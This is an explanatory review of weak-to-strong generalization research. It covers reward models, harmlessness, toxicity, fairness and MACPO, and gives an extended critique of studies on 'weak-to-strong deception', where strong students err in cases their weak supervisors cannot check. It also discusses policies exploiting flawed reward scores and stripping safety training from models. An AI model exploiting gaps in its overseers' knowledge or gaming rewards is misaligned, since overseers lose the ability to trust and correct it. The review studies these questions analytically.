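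A reward model matters because of what it teaches the assistant, and Burns and colleagues did not train any assistant against theirs. They took the accuracy of the reward model as the goal. In RLHF, the language model that produces responses is called the policy. Reinforcement learning changes it to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets out. π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the penalty for moving away from that model. The policy thus becomes more likely to give whatever responses score highly, including those with high scores they don't deserve.

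Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw that earns the reward model's highest scores. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on pairs. But if the system samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a flawed one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Reinforcement learning similarly favors these responses, making them more common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that a reward model must keep working on new outputs as the policy changes, and that researchers commonly judge its robustness by the policy it produces.

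In simulated control tasks, however, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies. These reward models learned from preferences generated from the true rewards, so the study doesn't cover errors that a student inherits from a weak supervisor.

Le and colleagues used their Llama reward models to pick the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. After naive finetuning on that dataset, the student chose correctly 53.6% of the time, and 55.5% with ANCHOR, compared with 25% for guessing. PGR can't be calculated because the comparison did not include the supervisor or the ceiling model. Picking from only four responses also puts little optimization pressure on the reward model. They left training a policy for future work.

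Other researchers have trained strong policies with weak signals but without a strong reward model in between, as Jeon and colleagues did in their DPO experiments. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) used small models to estimate a reward for each token (a word or part of a word) and improved policies up to 16.8 times the size of those models. The paper also found that training a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO or SimPO, a similar method, on an older, lower-quality dataset made the model steadily worse. The poor preferences came from the dataset rather than from a small model's labels, but the result illustrates how too much optimization on poor preferences can harm a policy.

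*SwS* (2025) comes closer to reinforcement learning under weak supervision. A teacher that was generally less accurate than the student supplied reference answers to synthetic problems, and training on them improved the student's policy. Before training, the method discarded problems on which student and teacher consistently disagreed, which removed many of the teacher's mistakes. This filtering requires definite answers to compare, which most preferences between chat responses don't provide.

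Several methods from 2026 transfer what a weak model learned in reinforcement learning instead of its judgements, as *Allspark* (2026) describes in its review of related work. One of them, Direct-OPD, comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026). It builds on a property of the objective above. The policy that maximises the objective is proportional to π_ref multiplied by e^(r/β), and taking logarithms gives

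$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where π* is the best policy and c depends only on the prompt. A weak model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning therefore contain the reward that trained it. If training raised one response from 2% to 4% and lowered another from 30% to 15%, the implicit reward favours the former, although the weak model still gives the latter more often. The strong model then trains on these changes, evaluated on its own responses.

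With the same number of training steps, applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferring the result this way worked better than applying it directly to a 7-billion-parameter model. But the weak model here passes on a reward that came from elsewhere, so if that reward is sound, the experiment doesn't test whether a strong model can overcome a weak supervisor's mistaken judgements.

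*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) replaces the reward with the weak model's written critique of each of the strong model's answers. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the critique, and the strong model learns to match the copy's behaviour without seeing the critique. The weak model does not need to know the right answer, because its critique only has to help the strong model use its own knowledge.

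None of these experiments trains a strong reward model on weak labels and then runs reinforcement learning against it. A direct test would be to train three copies of the same policy, one each against the supervisor, student and ceiling reward models, and have people judge the resulting assistants. PGR could then be calculated from those judgements instead of from accuracy on preference pairs. Burns and colleagues listed this kind of robustness to optimization among the open problems in 2023.

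## Harmlessness, toxicity and fairness

A language model that can identify a response as harmful can still write it. Weak labels might elicit a model's knowledge of what is harmful, just as they elicit its answers to science questions. But refusing to cause harm is partly a behavioural tendency, which pretraining on web text doesn't reliably produce, so later training has to instil it.

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four small chat models by finetuning them on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. The models' general abilities stayed about the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, covers researchers' argument that current safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so the model begins with a refusal but keeps its harmful knowledge. A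 student could therefore learn to refuse without learning anything about harm. It could also learn to label harmful text while its own responses stay the same.

PGR is harder to interpret for a disposition such as harmlessness than for classification accuracy. On a classification task, the strong ceiling estimates how well the large model can do. Harmlessness has no comparable limit, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. The ceiling run only shows how harmless the model became after a particular amount of training on a particular set of human choices, and a student could exceed it by refusing more often. A harmlessness score therefore means little without a helpfulness score.

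### Recognising unsafe prompts

In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) aimed to move from binary classification to practical alignment tasks. They used GPT-2 small to supervise GPT-2 medium on safety and legal reasoning, and used GPT-1 and GPT-2 for toxicity. OpenAI released these models in 2018 and 2019, and they are far weaker than the students in the 2023 experiments.

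| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying unsafe prompts, one supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Identifying unsafe prompts, several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |
| Toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.627 |

The safety score is a model's accuracy in sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, so the task is still binary classification. The dataset had 6,421 unsafe prompts, taken from the public collections AdvBench and S-Eval, and 5,047 safe ones. The collections contained too few safe prompts, so the researchers had ChatGPT write more, on subjects such as music festivals and the World Bank. A classifier could separate many of the ChatGPT-written prompts from the unsafe ones by topic or style, without learning what makes a request dangerous.

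For the voting method, Ye and colleagues trained several supervisors on different random samples of the training data. They combined the supervisors' predictions either by majority (hard voting) or by averaging their probabilities (soft voting). The student gained only 0.004 and the supervisors gained 0.006, so PGR fell slightly, although Ye and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement.

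The legal task came from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The model decides whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a question. Ye and colleagues plot accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), and describe a noticeable gain over the supervisor. This task again has two possible answers, and it involves no value that a model could adopt or reject.

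The paper's printed examples show why a small model's behaviour is a poor guide to its values. When asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, the supervisor replied that it was grateful for its parents. The student's reply was also irrelevant, and only the ceiling model refused. The first two replies were harmless only because they didn't address the request.

In their study of pretraining snapshots, Yao and colleagues trained students to predict which of two responses is more harmless, using 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They kept each language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on top. Training therefore could not change the text a snapshot would write, and the study tested only whether the students could recognise harmlessness.

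They also measured how well a linear probe could read harmlessness from each snapshot. For Pythia, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the students' scores. It predicted those scores better than the snapshot's pretraining loss did. This is good evidence that weak labels work by eliciting a distinction the model already represents, but it is not evidence about whether weak labels can make a model behave harmlessly.

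### Toxicity without a starting point

The toxicity experiment in the pilot study scored the text that the models generated. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence-level prompts from web text, which Perspective API rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues trained the models on prompts and continuations that scored below 0.5, then had each model continue new prompts and averaged the toxicity scores of its continuations.

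The student's average was 0.222, compared with 0.259 for its supervisor and 0.200 for the ceiling model. Under the paper's formula, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (0.222 − 0.259)/(0.200 − 0.259), or 0.627. The paper instead reports 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

Neither number shows that weak supervision made the student less toxic, because the paper reports no score for the strong model before training. PGR is 0.627 whatever that score was. If the strong model already averaged 0.222, the weak labels had no net effect. If it averaged 0.300, they produced 78% as much improvement as training on the original continuations. If it averaged 0.210, they made the model more toxic.

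Ye and colleagues used both GPT-1 and GPT-2 because earlier research had found that size has little effect on toxicity. If so, it's unclear in what sense the student was the stronger model, and the difference between supervisor and student may come from their pretraining data.

The student may also have learned only to imitate mild text. Perspective API helped select the training data and then scored the results, so training on any text that it rates as mild might have had the same effect. A control student trained on mild text from another source would have tested this. The score also doesn't measure quality. Both of the student's printed continuations are largely nonsense but scored below 0.5, which the paper counts as non-toxic.

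### Fairness needs a rule, robustness mostly needs ability

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, separated several properties that people often group together as trustworthiness. Their main experiments used Pythia 14M to supervise Pythia 410M on four tasks:

- **Fairness:** predicting from census data whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The measure of unfairness is the difference between how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women.
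- **Robustness to unfamiliar style:** judging the sentiment of reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- **Adversarial robustness:** classifying text that someone has altered slightly to mislead the model.
- **Privacy:** not reproducing text from emails in the training data when given the beginning of a passage.

Each property had its own change to training. For fairness, the researchers added a penalty to the supervisor's ordinary loss ℓ:

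$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda\,(a_i-\bar a)\,f_w(x_i)\Big]$$

Here a is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, ā is the average of a, and f_w is the supervisor's prediction. Suppose the data contain one person of each sex, and the supervisor predicts a 0.4 probability of a high income for the person with a = 1 and 0.2 for the other. The penalty before multiplying by λ is (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2)/2 = 0.05, and it would be zero if the predictions were equal. As printed, the penalty becomes negative if the supervisor favours the person with a = 0, so a λ that is too large could reverse the bias instead of removing it.

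The researchers added random noise to the numerical representations of words to handle unfamiliar styles, and mixed altered examples into training to improve adversarial robustness. For privacy, they used DP-SGD, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds noise to each update.

Pawelczyk and colleagues applied these changes to neither model, to the supervisor alone, or to both. They counted a success when the student did better than its supervisor and the ceiling model did better than the student:

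| Models trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The difference between fairness and robustness is consistent with fairness being a disposition and robustness depending on knowledge. Rewriting a review in Shakespearean English doesn't change its correct sentiment, so a model that understands language better should need less help to identify that sentiment. When only the supervisor received the extra training, it scored 72% on such reviews and its student scored 75%.

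Fairness in this sense doesn't follow from accuracy. In the census data, a larger share of men than women earned over $50,000, so even a perfect classifier would count as unfair. There is no reason to expect a stronger student to predict high incomes equally often for men and women unless training rewards it.

A fairer supervisor did provide some of that reward. Students of supervisors trained for fairness were fairer than students of ordinary ones, although they didn't surpass their supervisors. Similarly, the extra training raised the supervisor's adversarial robustness from 71% to 78%, and the student's also improved but stayed below 78%. The "No" in these two cells therefore means that the student didn't surpass its supervisor, even though it inherited some of the property. For a value such as fairness, it might be enough for the student to match its supervisor.

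The success in the last row is harder to credit to weak supervision, because the student had its own fairness penalty, which used each person's recorded sex. In effect, the researchers applied a human rule directly to the strong model. They did not train a student with this penalty under an ordinary supervisor, so the results don't show how much the supervisor's fairness contributed. For fairness and adversarial robustness, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%, while unfairness fell by as much as 60%.

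Privacy failed for a different reason. The supervisor's privacy training protected only the supervisor's own data, and the student could memorise the other emails it trained on. The student reproduced 45% of the tested text when neither model had privacy training, 44% when only the supervisor had it and 26% when both did. With privacy training, the supervisor reproduced 14%. The ceiling model was also no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap for the student to recover.

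Pawelczyk and colleagues found similar patterns for fairness and unfamiliar style at other model sizes, including a 6.9-billion-parameter student. Results for adversarial robustness were less consistent. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, students no longer outperformed their supervisors, even when both had the extra training. They also chose the strength of the adversarial training using results on the test data, so ground truth influenced that experiment.

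### MACPO and the exchange of responses

*MACPO* (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization; Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to instilling a disposition, because its supervisors wrote chat answers for the student to learn from. The supervisors were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the student was Llama 2 70B. All were base models, so assistant training could not already have taught them to refuse.

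The method gives every model a "negative" copy, trained to answer badly.

1. Finetune the supervisors on responses that humans preferred, and finetune the student on a supervisor's answers to new questions.
2. Finetune negative copies of the supervisors on undesirable responses, and a negative copy of the student on their answers. These copies stay fixed from then on.
3. Have all three supervisors answer each question. The student's preferred response is the one that it finds least surprising, judged by the probability it gives to the words. Its rejected response comes from its own negative copy.
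4. Train the student on these pairs with DPO, plus an ordinary finetuning loss on the preferred responses.
5. Train each supervisor in the same way, with the improved student's answers as preferred responses and the answers of that supervisor's own negative copy as rejected ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for three rounds in total.

Each model thus learns good behaviour from another model and learns to avoid bad behaviour that it would plausibly produce itself. A separate reward model scored the results from 0 to 100. The table includes self-rewarding, a method in which the student rates its own answers and trains on its ratings:

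| Method | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 |
| Confidence loss, adapted to text | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 51.79 | 57.77 | 60.14 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 |

Helpfulness rose along with harmlessness, so the students weren't just refusing everything. Comparisons by other judges agreed with the scores. On 100 harmlessness questions, GPT-4o preferred MACPO 76 times and naive finetuning 10 times. When human judges compared MACPO with the confidence loss, they preferred MACPO 69 times and the confidence loss 14 times.

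On the harmlessness data, the first round did no better than the confidence loss. Nearly all of the gain came in the second round, after the supervisors had learned from the student's answers. When Lyu and colleagues froze the supervisors, the student's scores fell. Scores also fell when the rejected responses came from the supervisors' negative copies. A student that used its own answers as the preferred ones began to deteriorate in the second round, and a student with only one supervisor began to deteriorate after the second round.

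The supervisors improved so much that they ended up ahead of the 70B students trained by the competing methods. A 7B model could behave better than a 70B model once it had better training, whereas on the text tasks of 2023 a small model couldn't catch up with GPT-4 because it lacked the ability. The supervisors had therefore largely lacked good examples at the start, and the experiment provides little evidence about harms that only the stronger model could recognise.

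The main results also leave out both the untrained student and a Llama 2 70B trained on human choices, so we can't calculate PGR or tell whether naive finetuning on weak answers made the base model more harmless. MACPO shows that small models can help shape a much larger model's behaviour. But its advantage over naive finetuning reflects the combined effect of repeated training, several supervisors and examples of bad behaviour, which the naive student never had.

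### Tests that start from a known baseline

Jeon and colleagues include a ceiling model, which MACPO lacks. In their DPO experiment on harmlessness, they compared the responses of the supervisor, student and ceiling model, so their PGR measures how the models behave rather than how well they predict labels. For one prompt about a lethal poison, GPT-4o judged only the responses of the RAVEN student and the ceiling model to be safer than the reference response. The RAVEN student's response warned about the dangers in detail. This single example is weak evidence, but a classifier's accuracy could not have shown how the responses differed.

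Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, compared four ways of training the two models on human preference data about helpfulness and safety. Either model could learn by supervised finetuning or by reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested whether each model gave the human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one:

$$C = \sigma\big(\ell(a_1)-\ell(a_2)\big)$$

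Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, a₁ is the preferred response and a₂ is the rejected one. If the averages are −1.0 and −1.4, C is σ(0.4), or about 0.60. C is computed from the trained assistant rather than a separate reward model, so it comes closer to measuring how the assistant tends to behave than a classifier's accuracy does. But an assistant can rank two finished responses correctly and still write a third that is worse than either. Osooli and colleagues focused mainly on cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. These errors were most strongly associated with high variance in the student's scores.

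Saha and colleagues removed their models' safety training to obtain a baseline. In each round, they generated new attack prompts, had automated evaluators score the models' responses for safety and helpfulness, and trained the models on the resulting preferences. They report that safety improved over the baseline by 41.2% on attack prompts and 35.0% on SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, while helpfulness was preserved.

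The evaluators had 8 and 13 billion parameters and the students only 1 to 2 billion, so this was not weak-to-strong training. The students had also previously learned to refuse, and restoring that behavior may be easier than instilling it. Training a base model on a smaller supervisor's labels would be a harder test, provided that the researchers first record how the model answers both dangerous and ordinary requests.

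## Strong students that go wrong where the supervisor lacks knowledge

Developers want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but training a model for one goal can make it worse at the other. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked which cases a weakly supervised student gets wrong when its goals conflict. The supervisor can notice and correct mistakes in cases it understands, but mistakes in other cases may go unnoticed.

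Yang and colleagues call this second pattern weak-to-strong deception. They found it in all their main experiments, and it generally became stronger as the ability gap between supervisor and student grew. In the version published at ICLR 2025, they describe the students as "intentionally producing misaligned behaviors" where their supervisors lack knowledge. However, the experiments measured where students made errors, and the training loss alone can push errors into those areas.

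### Four regions and a deception score

Each test case is a prompt with two responses, and the correct answer is the response the dataset marks as more harmless. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Yang and colleagues count a case as known to a model if this confidence is at least 0.75 and as unknown otherwise. The unknown cases therefore include both those where the supervisor is unsure, for example when it assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and those where it is confidently wrong, for example when it assigns 0.1.

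They apply this test to the supervisor and to the ceiling model, which is the strong model trained on ground truth. Each case then falls into one of four regions: known to both models, only to the ceiling model, only to the supervisor, or to neither.

The next step compares two students. One trained on weak labels for harmlessness alone, and the other trained on the same labels while a second goal pulled against them. The conflict tax consists of the test cases that the first student gets right and the second gets wrong. The deception score is the share of these cases that only the strong model knows:

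$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{conflict-tax cases that only the strong model knows}}{\text{all conflict-tax cases}}$$

Here is an invented example with ten cases:

| Case | Strong model's confidence | Supervisor's confidence | Known to | Student without conflict | Student with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Both | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Both | Right | Right |
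| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Both | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Strong model only | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.40 | Strong model only | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Strong model only | Right | Right |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Strong model only | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Supervisor only | Right | Right |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Neither | Right | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Neither | Wrong | Wrong |

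The conflict lowers the number of cases the student gets right from eight to four. The four lost cases, 3, 4, 5 and 9, are the conflict tax. Two of them, cases 4 and 5, are within the strong model's knowledge but not the weak model's, so the deception score is 2/4, or 0.5. Case 7 doesn't count, because the student got it wrong even without the conflict.

Yang and colleagues argue that a well-behaved student would first give up cases neither model knows, then those only the supervisor knows, then those both know. It would give up the cases only the student knows last, because these are the gains from weak-to-strong generalization and the supervisor can't check them. They therefore treat any score above zero as evidence of deception.

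That is a low bar. In the example, the student without conflict was right on eight cases, three of which were within the strong model's knowledge but not the weak model's. If the conflict had turned some of those eight into errors at random, the expected score would have been 3/8, or about 0.38. A deception score means little unless we compare it with this chance level.

### Three training losses

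Yang and colleagues randomly split CAI-Harmless, a public set of single-turn conversations, into three sets of 4,000 pairs. The supervisor and the ceiling model trained on the first set with true labels. The supervisor then labeled the second set for the student, and the third was the test set.

All the models in the first experiments were reward models. The supervisors were the four sizes of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019, and the students were larger GPT-2 models and two OPT models from Meta, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each student was trained for one epoch on soft weak labels.

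Let w be the weak label for a pair and M the student's prediction, both given as the probability that the harmless response is better. The student without conflict trains with the ordinary loss, CE(M, w).

For the explicit conflict, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the student further towards the harmful response whenever it already prefers that response:

$$L = \text{CE}(M, w) + a\cdot\text{CE}(M, 0)\quad\text{if } M<0.5$$

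If M is 0.5 or more, only the first term applies. The weight a sets the strength of the conflict and was 0.5 in the main experiments. The added term uses ground truth because it has to identify the harmful response correctly even if the supervisor can't.

The implicit conflict is closer to what developers do. The student trains on the weak labels for harmlessness and also on 4,000 pairs about helpfulness from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences:

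$$L = \text{CE}(M, w)\ \text{on harmlessness pairs} + \text{CE}(M, 1)\ \text{on helpfulness pairs}$$

Some loss of harmlessness is unsurprising, because the harmlessness labels come from a weak model and are often uncertain, while the helpfulness labels are true and certain.

### Scores for reward models and for preference optimization

Most students were more accurate on harmlessness than their supervisors, sometimes even with a conflicting goal, so the experiment reproduced weak-to-strong generalization. All the deception scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose with the student's strength and fell with the supervisor's when the other model was held fixed.

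Yang and colleagues suspected that soft labels made this easy, because a label such as 0.55 indicates the supervisor's low confidence. So they repeated the experiment with preference optimization, where the student only receives information about which response the supervisor picked. They used SimPO for the main runs and DPO for a second set, and added Mistral-7B as the strongest student.

The deception scores followed much the same pattern with both methods, but the students' accuracy did not. With SimPO, students supervised by the two smallest GPT-2 models were less accurate than their supervisors, and better supervisors did not consistently improve student accuracy. Weak-to-strong generalization was thus unreliable in the setting closer to practice, although the deception score was still positive.

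The meaning of "known" also changes with the method. For SimPO, Yang and colleagues compute confidence from each response's average log-probability per token, using the same formula as Osooli and colleagues. A confidence of 0.75 requires a difference of 1.10 between the two averages, so a case counts as "known" only if the strong model makes the tokens of the harmless response, on a geometric average, at least three times as probable as those of the harmful one. For DPO, they divide the total log-probability by 50 instead of the response's length, which they acknowledge introduces a length-related bias. In both cases, the threshold measures the difference between two scores, which is only indirect evidence of a model's knowledge of harm.

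Several variations left the main pattern in place:

- Thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 changed the scores slightly, but they still rose with the gap in ability.
- With Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters as students, the larger one had the higher scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of the same size as the smaller one, supported the view that capability matters and not size alone.
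- When the goal was honesty instead of harmlessness, GPT-2 models also had positive scores. The preferred response there was to decline an unanswerable question, and the conflicting goal was again helpfulness. This test was small, with 400 pairs in each of the three sets.

Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost. The general trend appears across many pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but a difference between two individual scores may be noise.

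Single runs also make the conflict tax harder to interpret. Two students trained identically except for their random seed would disagree on some test cases, mostly ones where both are near 0.5. Some cases would therefore go from right to wrong without any conflict, and the method would count them as conflict tax. Training a second student without conflict would have shown how many such cases to expect and how they spread over the four regions.

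### Three attempts at a remedy

If students learn from the supervisor's wrong and low-confidence labels where it lacks knowledge, removing those labels should help. Yang and colleagues removed every pair on which the supervisor's confidence in the correct answer was below 0.75. They trained the student with SimPO on the remaining pairs, which all had correct, confident labels, and an equal number of helpfulness pairs. The deception scores stayed about as high as before. The filter requires ground truth to identify correct labels, so it could not have been used in practice even if it had worked.

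Yang and colleagues concluded that some deeper mechanism must let students perceive the limits of a supervisor's knowledge. They suggest that a student might infer those limits from the kinds of examples it receives. A simpler explanation is that filtering leaves the student with no harmlessness labels for the cases the supervisor doesn't know, so no label counteracts the effect of helpfulness training on its answers to those cases. Shi and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, similarly warn that simply removing wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave students weak on hard ones.

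The second attempt used a loss that multiplies each pair's term by |2w − 1|, so a label of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8 and a label of 0.6 gets only 0.2. Yang and colleagues tested it on reward models with the implicit conflict, and it had little effect. This too can be explained without assuming any intention on the student's part, because the loss further weakens the harmlessness signal where the supervisor is unsure and leaves the helpfulness signal as strong as before.

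Yang and colleagues got better results from bootstrapping, in which they put one intermediate model between the GPT-2 or OPT supervisor and Mistral-7B and added the conflicting goal only in the last stage. Mistral's deception score was consistently lower than with direct supervision, and its accuracy on harmlessness was higher, unlike in the 2023 preference experiments. The deception scores remained well above zero, however, and they describe the benefit as limited. They suggest that bootstrapping helps because the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the first supervisor's doesn't. Better labels would reduce the student's errors on those cases whether or not it was trying to deceive.

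### Where the loss pushes a case

The student in these experiments can't deceive the supervisor in the usual sense of making it believe something false, because the supervisor finishes its labels before the student starts training and never receives the student's answers. The loss doesn't reward errors for being hard to detect, though it does penalize an error less when the supervisor's label has low confidence.

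The paper doesn't calculate the effect of this with the explicit conflict and soft labels, but a short calculation follows directly from the printed loss. When the student currently prefers the harmful response in a training pair, M is below 0.5 and the added term applies.

1. Written out, the loss for this pair is

$$L = -w\log M-(1-w)\log(1-M)-a\log(1-M)$$

2. The last two terms both contain log(1 − M), so they combine into −(1 − w + a) log(1 − M).
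3. At the lowest point of the loss, the pull towards harmlessness equals the pull towards harm:

$$\frac{w}{M}=\frac{1-w+a}{1-M}$$

4. Solving for M gives the resting point:

$$M=\frac{w}{1+a}$$

Without the conflict, a is zero and the student's prediction settles at w, the supervisor's label. With a = 0.5, it settles at w/1.5 if w is below 0.75, since w/1.5 is then below 0.5. If w is above 0.75, the prediction rises past 0.5, where the added term disappears, and continues towards w.

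| Weak label w | Settles without conflict at | Resting point with a = 0.5 | Result for a case that starts on the harmful side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | Wrong with or without conflict |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | Wrong only with conflict |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 | Wrong only with conflict |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | On the boundary |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Moves to the harmless side, right |

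Yang and colleagues also chose 0.75 as the boundary between what the supervisor knows and what it doesn't. In this calculation, the cases that become wrong because of the conflict have labels from 0.5 up to 0.75, so they all count as unknown to the supervisor. Each one that the ceiling model knows adds to the deception score. A more capable ceiling model will know more of them, so the score should also tend to rise with the student's strength.

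For example, suppose the student gives the harmless response a probability of 0.45. The push on the response's score is w − (1 + a)M. If the weak label is 0.9, the push is 0.9 − 0.675 = 0.225, towards harmlessness. If the label is 0.6, the push is 0.6 − 0.675 = −0.075, towards harm. This difference comes from the supervisor's confidence, and it doesn't require the student to have a concept of a supervisor.

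The two boundaries happen to match because of the values chosen, and the explanation doesn't depend on an exact match. With a threshold of 0.80 or 0.85, every trapped case would still count as unknown. With 0.70, only those with labels from 0.70 to 0.75 would no longer count. This fits the finding that other thresholds gave a similar pattern.

The calculation concerns training cases, whereas the deception score uses test cases that the student has never trained on. The calculation can explain the score only if the student carries the effect over to similar test cases. That seems plausible, since a small model's uncertainty probably depends on features such as topic and wording that the student can recognise, but Yang and colleagues did not measure whether it happens.

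The students also had little time to reach any resting point. With 4,000 pairs, batches of 32 and a single pass, training consisted of 125 updates, and each pair contributed to only one of them. The calculation shows which way the loss pushes a prediction, but not where the prediction ended up. In this account, a case already on the harmless side stays there, so the trap affects only cases that start or fall below 0.5. Before training, a new output layer contains no information about harm, so presumably many pairs start below 0.5.

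### Implicit conflict and hard labels

The formula w/(1+a) doesn't apply to the implicit conflict, which has no added term that switches on at 0.5. But with soft labels, an error still adds less to the loss where the supervisor has low confidence. Suppose training on helpfulness pushes the student to 0.4 on two harmlessness pairs, one with a weak label of 0.6 and the other with a weak label of 0.9. The harmlessness loss rises by 0.08 above its minimum for the first pair and by 0.55 for the second. A student that minimises the total loss will tend to get the first kind of pair wrong, because the error adds about a seventh as much to the loss.

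SimPO and DPO use hard labels, so a single label doesn't show how confident the supervisor was, but a group of labels can. If the supervisor picks the harmless response in 90 of 100 similar pairs, the labels favour it by a margin of 80. If it picks the harmless response in only 60, most of the labels cancel out and the margin is 20. A student that can't tell the pairs in a group apart therefore gets a weaker push towards harmlessness in the second group, and a conflicting goal can more easily overcome that push.

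This hypothesis about the SimPO and DPO results isn't derived from their losses. It also doesn't cover the filtered runs, which kept only correct labels. In those runs, the missing labels are the more likely cause.

The one case the paper describes in detail fits the idea of a weak push. A user asks about ways to steal electricity. One response lists methods, and the other points to legal help with energy costs. GPT-2, the supervisor, gives the second response a confidence of 0.43, so it slightly favors the harmful list. The ceiling version of Mistral-7B gives the harmless response 0.99. The student gives it 0.53 without the helpfulness data and 0.30 with them.

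Yang and colleagues count this as a case where the strong model knew the answer, but the confidence of 0.99 comes from the copy trained on true labels. The weakly supervised student started out barely favouring the correct answer, and by the paper's own threshold it didn't know it. Helpfulness training moved the student by about 0.97 in log-odds, the scale on which these models add up evidence. The same shift would have taken a student with a confidence of 0.75 to about 0.53, which is still correct. So the example shows a hesitant answer that changed under modest pressure, and it looks little like a confident judgement that the student chose to hide.

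### The authors' argument from growth

Yang and colleagues considered whether the deception score could rise with student strength even if the models had no tendency to deceive. A stronger model knows more, so the region that only it knows grows, and more of the conflict tax would fall there by chance. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, they compared the size of this region with the deception score for increasingly strong students. The score grew faster than the region, especially with the explicit conflict. They concluded that the main cause is probably that stronger models tend to deceive more.

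The comparison is good evidence that errors don't fall at random. It doesn't separate deception from weak pushes, because weak pushes also concentrate errors where the supervisor is unsure. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know half of the test cases, but 90% of the conflict tax falls on this half, simply because its labels are weaker there. A first strong model knows 20% of these cases and a second one knows 60%. If what a strong model knows is spread evenly over them, the figures are:

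| | Region that only the strong model knows | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| First strong model | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second strong model | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

The region grows by 20 percentage points and the score by 36, although the students are equally likely to fail where the supervisor is unsure. Both triple. If the measured scores grew by a larger factor than the region, the tax must have become more concentrated as students improved, and this simple model wouldn't explain why. Stronger students might learn more precisely which cases have hesitant labels, or they might tend to deceive.

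Yang and colleagues also plotted the conflict tax over all four regions. As the strong model improved, the tax shifted towards the cases "known only to the strong model". The same reasoning applies here, since a stronger ceiling model moves many cases into that region from "known to neither", even if the student makes the same errors.

### Students without a conflicting goal

In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues also test whether students deceive their supervisors when there is no conflicting goal. They take the cases that the ceiling model gets right and the student trained only on weak labels gets wrong. The absolute deception score is the share of these cases that fall within the strong model's knowledge but outside the supervisor's. Most of the scores were well above zero and rose with the gap in ability, but they were lower than the deception scores under conflicting goals.

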